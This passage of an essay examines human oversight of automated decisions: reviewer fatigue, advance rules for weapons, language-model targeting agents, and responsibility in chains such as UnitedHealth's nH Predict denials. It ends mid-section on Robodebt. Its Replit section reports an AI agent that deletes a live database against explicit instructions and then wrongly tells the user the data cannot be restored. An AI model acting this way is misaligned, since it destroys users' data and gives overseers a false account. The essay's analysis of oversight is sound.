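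Despite these limits, planting errors provides the most direct evidence of whether they change a reviewer's decisions. Neely recommends it to any executive who claims that human oversight is a safeguard.

### Limiting the workload

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described abandoning their review of what AI agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. According to the study, someone who repeatedly approves an agent's requests may do so because they are tired or in a hurry, rather than because they trust it.

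Employers can make this worse by rewarding speed. A former Cigna medical director, Debbie Day, alleged that the company tracked how long doctors took to review claims and used scores based on their speed to help decide raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna said it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors.

It is harder to say what limit would work. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous, with effects that may depend on the task. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) mentions a maximum duration for oversight tasks as a possible item on a regulator's checklist. An inspector can easily verify such a limit, but finding out whether it makes people catch more errors would take an experiment comparing different workloads.

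Another way to reduce the load is to send people fewer cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, both AI agent developers, consider approval fatigue a central weakness of human review, because users who get constant requests start approving them without looking. Microsoft has argued for referring only the more consequential or uncertain actions to a person. The city would then have to choose which buildings an official sees. If it chose them by the model's uncertainty, nobody would look at the occupied houses that the model got wrong with high confidence.

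### Giving reasons for agreement

If reviewers have to explain their decision only when they disagree with the system, agreeing is easier. An organisation could remove this difference by requiring written reasons in both cases.

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct figure for any error they flagged. Paying a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

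Beck and colleagues, however, tested corrections rather than written reasons. Their results are evidence against making disagreement harder, but not quite evidence that making agreement equally hard will improve judgments. The Allegheny staff overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels even though each override needed a supervisor's approval, so extra work doesn't always deter people who have a good reason to disagree.

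Written reasons can also become a formality. An official can paste "no signs of occupation" into every file, or have a language model write something more convincing. The council would learn more by asking for reasons specific to each building and checking a sample of them against the files. If an official writes that the back of a house looks abandoned, and the file has no photograph of the back, the council has good grounds to ask how the official knew.

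## Whether a judgment made in advance is enough

Planted files and written reasons are ways to check an official who reviews each building. A council could instead make one decision in advance and skip the reviews. Suppose councillors study the vacancy model for a month, then vote to have every building that scores 0.999 or higher demolished without anyone reviewing its file. They expect at most about one in 1,000 of these demolitions to destroy an occupied home, and they accept that.

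Arguably, the councillors have judged every case under their rule. Their vote met the four conditions for a judgment, including the last, since they would have rejected the rule if the model had been much worse. People already accept this reasoning elsewhere. An airbag inflates without the driver's approval, and a nuclear reactor shuts itself down when its pressure gets too high, but few people complain that these acts lack human judgment. Engineers decided beforehand when each device should act, knowing that it would sometimes act by mistake.

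A rule can also get far more thought than a single case. A month of study and a public debate may well produce a better judgment than 96 seconds with a file, and residents can object to a published rule before anyone loses a home because of it.

The councillors based their vote on how well the rule works overall, and would have voted differently if the model had been wrong ten times as often. They accepted the loss of one home in 1,000, but nobody judged that this family's house was empty. Washing on the line there would have changed nothing, because the rule takes no account of it. Whether the councillors' judgment is enough therefore depends on how much the cases can differ in ways that the rule ignores.

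### What makes an airbag acceptable

An airbag's controller measures how suddenly the car slows down and fires the bag if the change is sudden enough. A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as power, pressure and temperature with fixed limits. Both respond to a narrow set of physical conditions. Engineers can reproduce these in tests, so they know roughly how often each device will fail or act without need. An airbag has to inflate in less time than a blink, so no driver could make the decision. A regulator approved the rules, so we can identify who accepted the errors.

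The errors are also easier to accept than a wrongful demolition. An unnecessary reactor shutdown loses some electricity, but the operator can restart the reactor. An airbag can injure someone, but it mostly endangers the people it protects.

Even when a person has no time to decide in the moment, an organisation needs a separate reason to let a machine act on a rule at all. The organisation may also have created the hurry. If the city sends the contractor a list every evening, its officials have to finish it by then, though most derelict buildings could wait another week.

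Even the airbag shows how rule-makers can overlook a type of case. American regulators first based their crash test on an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which required a powerful bag. The test showed little about how such a bag would affect a child in the front seat. The regulators later attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, and many of the dead were children. Nearly 90% of these deaths were in cars made before 1998, when manufacturers began fitting less forceful bags. Airbags have saved far more people than they have killed, so the original rule was much better than none. But the rule became safer because people counted the deaths, worked out who was dying and changed it.

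The council's rule needs the same attention. If a shelter closes and people move into vacant buildings, perhaps five in 1,000 of the buildings above the threshold will be occupied. Although the rule and the software have not changed since the vote, nobody has accepted that rate, because the councillors agreed to a loss of one in 1,000.

### The American standard for weapons

Lethal force is a hard case for advance judgment because errors are irreversible and conditions can change within minutes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further intervention, and it allows such weapons if they pass a review.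 A person therefore doesn't have to approve every target, and the judgment can come earlier, when officials approve the design or a commander decides where and when to use the weapon.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the United States explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. The rest of the directive is more specific, and it deals with each of the features that make an airbag acceptable:

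| Feature | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| Narrow conditions | The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator |
| Known errors | Testers must try it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts |
| No time for a person to act | Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks can skip the senior review, if they target objects and not people |
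| Named authority | Three senior officials must approve other autonomous weapons before development, and three again before use |

The directive also explicitly accepts some errors. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is acceptance in Rudner's sense, although the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

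The Pentagon's policy also requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures become substantially different from those that officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The requirement also depends on somebody noticing the change. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the answer is worrying because these officials are building systems that may identify targets.

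A review every few years can't account for changes during an attack. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the directive, an operator can properly select a particular formation as a target, but not a general class such as one model of tank. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The commander judged the formation a legitimate target, but that doesn't settle whether a lone tank beside a farmhouse is one.

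Approving an area instead of a target makes this problem worse. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever launches such a swarm has judged the area. That judgment may be enough if the area holds only enemy troops, but it doesn't cover a soldier who starts to surrender after the launch.

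In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline has passed, but it isn't clear whether the department has issued a new text. A Senate defence bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what that would look like either.

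Some military planners expect people to decide less in the moment. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, argued for a form of advance judgment in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He can see a future in which AI determines the targets, but thinks people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend.

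### Agents that choose their own steps

That confidence is harder to justify when a system chooses how to reach a goal. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers agents built on language models that combine military intelligence, such as drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks probably holds a hostage, and ask it to find out which. The agent chooses which sensors to use and which reports to rely on. It might match a patch of blue recorded by three cameras to the hostage's clothes.

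Davidovic argues that the features that make these agents useful also displace human judgment:

- They take the initiative, including over when to ask a person for input.
- They interpret unclear data and instructions.
- They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder them as things change.
- They remember earlier cases, and may accept weaker evidence because of what they remember.

A programmer can write a rule that the agent must ask a person when it is unsure. But if a language model interprets that rule, the model also determines what counts as unsure.

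As a minimum standard, Davidovic proposes that a person's judgment should be part of an ordinary explanation of the outcome, one of the things people would mention first if asked why the army hit this target and not another. The way an army combines its intelligence is usually a large part of that explanation. Davidovic concludes that if an agent combines the intelligence, the people around it no longer meet the standard.

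The judgment people exercised when they designed and tested the agent might be enough, since participants in international discussions increasingly accept that human judgment can come before a weapon is deployed. Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide at every step, but argues that a judgment can be too far from the outcome to serve its purpose. People want human judgment over weapons for safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions. If neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain why a particular house was hit, the earlier judgment does little to serve any of these purposes.

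Davidovic gives a similar answer to people who would rely on a final human approval. A police officer might tell a prosecutor that someone like the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leave out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. She made the decision, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. A military officer who approves a strike after reading an agent's summary is in the prosecutor's position.

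The analogy is good, though it also shows that the problem is older than AI, since commanders have always depended on staff who decide what to show them. With AI, there may now be no person who made the selection, and so nobody to ask why the alibi was missing.

A recent Russian strike shows that Davidovic's standard depends on more than how much the software does. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes an investigation into a drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. People directed the drone to the station, and its software reportedly picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The human judgment explains most of the outcome, because anyone who sends an armed drone to a petrol station can expect to endanger the people there, whichever tank it hits.

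Davidovic doesn't say how far is too far, and calls this one of the most important questions in the debate. A defender of advance judgment could suggest answering it with error rates. Developers would run an agent through 10,000 realistic exercises and count its mistakes, and a named official would accept or reject the result, as for an airbag. But if the agent's memory later leads it to act on weaker evidence than it did in the tests, the measured rate no longer applies. Developers could partly fix this by resetting the memory and putting the most important limits in ordinary code. Davidovic also recommends parts that no language model interprets, along with new testing methods. The official would then at least be accepting the errors of a system that stays roughly the same.

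The argument is conceptual and partly about the future. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the company Anduril, is built around a language-model agent. But the Pentagon said in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for commanders and would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". If Davidovic is right, having a person approve every target would not be enough to keep that promise.

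### Twenty seconds

Israel's war in Gaza provides a disputed example of advance approval combined with a quick final check. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The report relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man.

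According to these officers, about two weeks into the war the army began letting officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. They said it did so after staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% belonged to militants. They also said that the army had at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said army rules require analysts to examine each target independently and officers to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. A description of the rules doesn't refute the account of what people did in practice, but that account comes from anonymous sources, and there are no public records of how long approvals usually took.

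If the officers are right, the final check was very weak because it tested only whether the target was a man. It would not have caught a man whom the system had confused with someone else. The argument for advance judgment would then have to rest on the earlier decision, which had a measured error rate and the backing of an authority. According to the report, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at one stage. If 10% of those were errors, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army didn't attack everyone on the list. The sample also tested only whether someone was a militant, not whether they were at home or who else was there.

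The reported allowance for civilian deaths is different, because it would mean that someone foresaw those deaths and accepted them. A judgment can meet all four conditions and still be terrible, so showing that a rule's author knew its consequences isn't enough to defend the rule.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have not yet decided how much of the judgment about using a weapon can be made in advance. Experts in a UN group on autonomous weapons have been negotiating a draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". States agreed on basic elements of a definition of these weapons in September 2026. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on rules, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China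 abstained.

Governments took up the question at a conference in Geneva. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules on 21 November 2026, a day after the conference was due to end. According to the same report, experts have two years to write the rules, and governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

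The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons would fit the airbag argument well, because nobody can accept a weapon's errors in advance without being able to foresee them. The ban on targeting people would rule out even a weapon with a low and well-measured error rate, so someone who thinks that advance judgment is enough would need another reason to support it.

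### A deleted database

People also give standing permissions to software agents, usually with much less thought than an army gives to a weapon. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had instructed the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that he couldn't restore the data, but the restoration worked when he tried it.

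In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They object to the word "autonomous" because it draws attention away from these decisions. They are right that people made such a deletion possible, but the person who gave the permission had not necessarily accepted the deletion.

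Lemkin had accepted that an agent would edit his database while it built the application. He presumably expected some mistakes, such as a broken page or a badly named column. He hadn't accepted the loss of the live data, and he clearly refused it when he told the agent to stop making changes. His refusal had no effect because it relied on the agent to obey, and the agent could still delete everything. By then Lemkin had complained publicly that the agent overwrote code and made up data, so he had some reason to doubt that it would follow instructions. By continuing to use it with live data, he accepted some risk, though probably less than he faced.

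Replit had more control over the size of that risk. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Before that, a customer who gave permission to experiment could easily permit the deletion of live data without noticing.

This permission had none of the features that make an airbag's rule acceptable. It covered almost anything the agent might do to the database, nobody had measured how often the agent would do something destructive, and it isn't clear that anyone had weighed the deletion of live data. There was also no hurry, so the agent could have waited for Lemkin to come back from lunch.

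An organisation can let an agent do reversible work under a standing permission and require separate approval for the rest. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a US military policy of this kind that took effect in September 2026. Developers may use AI to write code, but a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Like any reviewer, that person can start approving changes without properly checking them. Replit's separation of the databases guards against the most destructive mistakes without relying on a reviewer, because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it.

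## How long decision chains lose their owner

Within days of the deletion at Replit, anyone following the story knew who had given the agent its permission and who ran the company that built it. Most automated decisions in large organisations involve more people. A vendor builds a model, an analyst runs it, a reviewer approves the output and a contractor acts on it. Someone harmed by the result may spend a year trying to find out who made the decision, because each person they ask may truthfully say that someone else did.

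### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean several things. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for everyone's safety. He was also responsible for the loss because he caused it, the courts held him responsible for the damage, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. In Hart's story all of this falls on one man. After a wrongful demolition, it could fall on several people and bodies:

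- The driver who knocks down the wall causes the loss, as do others whose acts led to it.
- The housing director has the role of making sure that demolitions are safe.
- The official who clicked "approve" has to explain the decision to the council.
- The council is liable, so it pays the family.
- A manager who ended inspections despite warnings is to blame.

Here, the owner of a decision is an identifiable person who could have stopped the act, whose role gave them access to the facts needed to understand it, and who must explain it. Ownership is separate from liability, since an insurer may pay for a demolition it knew nothing about. It is also separate from blame. An official who sends an inspector and waits for objections before a demolition owns the decision even if a family moves in the night before the crew comes, but may have done nothing wrong.

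A person who handles a case from beginning to end is usually its owner. In a longer chain, the person who understands the case may have no power to stop the act, and a press officer who had no part in it may explain it to the public.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking whether each official's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because a minister may know or control little, and blaming the whole organisation, because that excuses each member.

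In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. A machine that keeps learning after its release may follow rules that nobody wrote and that change with its experience. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold its makers or operators responsible for actions they could neither predict nor control.

In a problem of many hands, the knowledge and control exist but are scattered among people. One person knows that the meter readings are old and another could call off the crew, but they never speak. In a responsibility gap, people couldn't have foreseen the act even by pooling everything they knew. A thorough investigation can therefore solve a problem of many hands, but if Matthias is right, in some cases it would find nobody responsible.

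Some doubt that such cases are common. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. One can also reply to Matthias that people at least know an unpredictable machine is unpredictable. Someone who lets an erratic dog off the lead in a playground is responsible when it bites a child, even if they didn't foresee which one. Similarly, an official who gives a self-modifying system the power to demolish houses may be unable to explain why it picked a particular house, but can still explain the decision to give it that power.

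This reply is weaker when people tested a system carefully and it failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Perhaps nobody is to blame for that, as with some accidents, but somebody chose to use the system and has to explain the choice.

### The estimate in Frances Walter's file

A 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, begins with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin. In June 2019 she was in a nursing home recovering from a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, covered her through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people, and had hired a company called NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care.

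NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million earlier patients. It estimated a stay of 16.6 days for Walter. On the 17th day, Security Health Plan stopped paying, saying she was ready to return to the apartment where she lived alone. Medical notes from that month recorded pain at the top of the scale. She couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

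| Link | Received | Added | Signed or decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth staff | Walter's medical details | Answers to the software's questions, which produced the estimate | Nothing that ended payment |
| NaviHealth medical director | The estimate and, presumably, her records | The view that she had recovered enough | That she no longer met Medicare's criteria, two days before the denial |
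| Security Health Plan | NaviHealth's assessment | The insurer's authority | To stop paying |
| Federal judge, over a year later | Walter's appeal | A review of the insurer's reasons | That the decision was "at best, speculative" and the insurer owed for more than three weeks of care |

The table's entry for NaviHealth's staff is based on the routine STAT observed in 2023, when a case manager typed in a patient's diagnoses and answered questions such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon. STAT doesn't name the person who did this for Walter.

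The figure of 16.6 days began as an estimate of how long Walter would stay, based on how long similar patients had stayed. The medical director cited it as evidence that Walter herself had recovered enough to lose her coverage. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay also depends on whether the patient has family at home and can afford to remain. Some of the earlier patients may have left because their own insurers stopped paying. If the figure is an average, many of them also stayed longer than 16.6 days. It isn't clear that anyone had ever decided that the software's output could be used as evidence of a particular patient's recovery.

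The medical director comes closest to owning the decision. A physician who had read the notes could understand Walter's condition, and could presumably have concluded that she still qualified. But nobody had to justify the decision to Walter when it would have helped. She used up her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, while she fought the denial. She died shortly before Christmas 2022. Security Health Plan declined to answer STAT's questions about her, citing privacy law.

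The people who had shaped the tool were even further from the denials. Tom Scully, who founded NaviHealth, had bought the small firm that developed the algorithm, then sold NaviHealth in 2015. The company changed owners again in 2018 and 2020. When STAT told Scully about the denials, he defended the concept but said he couldn't comment on what might have changed since he sold his stake.

### Measuring staff against the estimate

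UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020, almost a year after Walter's denial. What STAT found out about staff targets shows how an estimate can become an instruction, but most of it dates from after the purchase, so it doesn't show what pressure anyone was under in her case.

In 2022 NaviHealth gave case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. In 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined total for all of a case manager's patients. A case manager with ten patients and a projected total of 170 days could therefore exceed the projection by less than 1.7 days. If one sick patient stayed three extra days, the case manager would miss the target unless other patients left early.

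A target like this also makes the software look accurate. If staff discharge patients on the projected date, the projections will look nearly perfect in the records, regardless of the patients' condition when they left. Any later model trained on those records would learn from the target as well as from patients' recoveries.

NaviHealth fired Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, in 2023. She said it was for missing performance goals, including this one, and paperwork deadlines. She visited patients in person, and some of their relatives screamed at her. She told them she was only a messenger because a company physician made the final decision.

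Those physicians had the authority Lynch lacked, but some may not have had her knowledge. In 2021, employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If that was true, a physician who didn't know the patients could overrule the employees who did.

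Appeals could have shown managers where the estimates were wrong. According to former employees, managers responded to appeals by asking case managers what they could have done differently to get the patient home by the projected date, rather than by questioning the projection.

NaviHealth disputed much of this. It said the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and didn't apply to the care of any individual patient. A senior manager said the company was unaware of the complaint about the physician and trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

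### UnitedHealth's account and the lawsuit

The estates of two former patients sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, and other patients and estates joined later. Walter's family isn't among the plaintiffs, and her insurer isn't a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

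UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a chain in which every denial has an owner. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training and review the patient's clinical information individually. The company calls nH Predict a support tool that helps people plan for future care. NaviHealth had earlier described it similarly in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

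This seems to conflict with what former case managers told STAT. If coordinators can approve more days on their own, any of them can prevent a denial. But Lynch and others said that the company refused most of their requests to extend a stay, when they dared to make them. Both accounts could be partly true, because an organisation can formally authorise its staff to approve care and then use a target to penalise them for doing so.

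The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota thought the incentives mattered. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. It also ordered the company to disclose whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and who sat on its internal AI Review Board. The plaintiffs didn't get the source code. The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' claim, but a company that hires a firm to control costs might deny more care even without an algorithm.

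One of UnitedHealth's objections illustrates the problem of many hands. The company argued that naming everyone involved in issuing notices that end coverage would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees. Yet it had already identified the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims, so its records could still be used to connect a particular patient to a particular physician.

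The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota hasn't yet decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions and expressly left that question for later in the case. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, which means the named plaintiffs can't yet sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which ran to 18 September, showed no ruling on certification.

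People often cite the case for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, that figure comes from the complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate for all denials.

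### How much depended on each person

The dispute between UnitedHealth and its former staff is partly about who could have changed the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure this. They ask how many other things would have to change before an outcome depended on one person's act. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is:

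1 / (k + 1)

Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0. In their example, a candidate wins an election 6–5. Any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

Now suppose that three officials each have a veto over a demolition and all three approve it. Any one of them could have saved the house by refusing, so each scores 1. Each would still score 1 if the city added another 27 officials with vetoes who also approved. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because they aren't shares of a fixed total. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point when he denied that responsibility is like a bucket, with less left in it after somebody has taken some.

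The result is different if the software passes a refused file to another official until somebody approves it. With five willing officials, the demolition would depend on any one of them only if the other four became unwilling. If all five have approved, each scores 1/5. If the software sends the file to one official at a time, the official who signs scores 1/5 and the four who never saw it score 0. Chockler and Halpern treat two children throwing rocks at a bottle the same way. Suzy's rock hits first and she scores 1/2, while Billy, whose rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, scores 0.

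A person's causal responsibility falls when the case could be rerouted to someone else or when they lack the authority to change the outcome, not merely because the chain is long. By UnitedHealth's account, a coordinator could have prevented a denial by approving more care, and therefore scores 1. By the former employees' account, a physician would have refused the extra days anyway, so both people would have had to act differently to prevent the denial, and the coordinator's score drops to 1/2. The physician who signs the denial scores 1 on both accounts, provided that the company wouldn't have sent the case to a colleague more willing to sign.

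Knowledge affects blame rather than causal responsibility. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug may have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death but deserve no blame if nobody could have known about the side effect. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as, roughly, the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they believe before acting. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

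Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that the software will pass a refusal to four willing colleagues, and a 20% chance that the refusal will save the house. The degree of blame for approving is then:

(0.8 × 1/5) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.36

This gives managers an incentive to tell staff that refusing is pointless, even if it isn't, because that belief lowers everyone's degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest a way round this by noting that, at least in legal arguments, what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know. By that standard, an official who could have learned with one phone call that refusals are final would have a degree of blame of 1.

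The formula leaves out intentions and the other options a person had, and Chockler and Halpern say that moral questions require both. Thompson didn't accept "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" as an excuse, so he wouldn't have treated a score of 1/5 as a fifth of the guilt. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, because normality affects what people call a cause. That effect may explain why few people would name the bulldozer driver, who was doing routine work, before the manager who cancelled the inspections.

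### Checks that fail together

Organisations often respond to mistakes by adding another approval. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of a model's errors. If three such reviewers work independently, together they miss 21.6% of the errors (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the later two trust the first, they miss 60%, the same as one reviewer. If a model had labelled 50 occupied houses "empty", about 11 would be demolished after three independent reviews, compared with 30 if the later reviewers trusted the first.

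Adding reviewers can let more errors through. If the first reviewer relaxes because two colleagues will look at the file later, and catches only 20% of errors, the chain misses 80% if those colleagues catch nothing more. One careful reviewer would have done better. This is automation bias spread over several people, and each colleague's signature makes the output look more authoritative.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they all read the same file. Suppose that 30% of errors leave no trace in the file because nobody photographed the back of those houses. If each reviewer still catches 40% of all errors, each catches four sevenths of the errors that do leave a trace. Three independent reviewers would then all miss about 35.5% of errors, made up of the 30% that leave no trace and about 5.5% that do. Adding more reviewers could not bring the total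 below 30%, but it could fall further if one of them went to look at the house.

NaviHealth's assessments of Walter repeated the same estimate, and the insurer then followed it. The assessments may have looked like several separate findings that she had recovered, but they all relied on that one number. A city could reduce this problem by hiding the model's score and earlier reviewers' conclusions from one reviewer, or by giving that reviewer a different source of evidence.

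### Distance from the harm

Long chains may also make it easier for people to do things they would refuse to do in person. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants at Yale to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram ran many versions of the experiment, usually with 40 people in each, and varied how close participants were to the learner and to the act of shocking him.

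| The participant's position | Share who continued to the highest shock |
|---|---|
| Does another part of the task while someone else gives the shocks | 92.5% |
| Gives the shocks, with the learner in another room | 65% |
| Gives the shocks, with the learner in the same room | 40% |
| Has to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |

In the version with the highest share, participants also watched another person obey, so distance may not explain the whole difference. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann tested the effect of distance more directly in Australia in 1974, by having some participants pass on the orders to give shocks and others carry them out. About 54% of those who passed on orders continued to the end, compared with 28% of those who gave the shocks.

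These results need some caution. A later analysis of Milgram's archive found that participants who fully believed the shocks were real were less likely to obey, so the high obedience rates may partly reflect people who had realized they were fake. The experiments also put people under direct pressure from an authority in the same room, unlike most office work. But the pattern is similar in both studies, and an official who clicks "approve" on a list of addresses is more like someone who passes on an order than someone who carries it out.

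At NaviHealth, the people closest to the patients did not have the power to decide. Lynch found it hard to look patients in the eye, but she believed that the decision belonged to a physician. The physicians saw only documents, and some may not have seen even those. If distance has the effect that these experiments suggest, this arrangement would be very effective at reducing staff resistance to ending payments, though nothing shows that anyone at NaviHealth intended this.

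### Looking for the owners of Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a long chain of decisions, and somebody with legal powers investigated who was responsible for them. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to find people who might have been overpaid welfare. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

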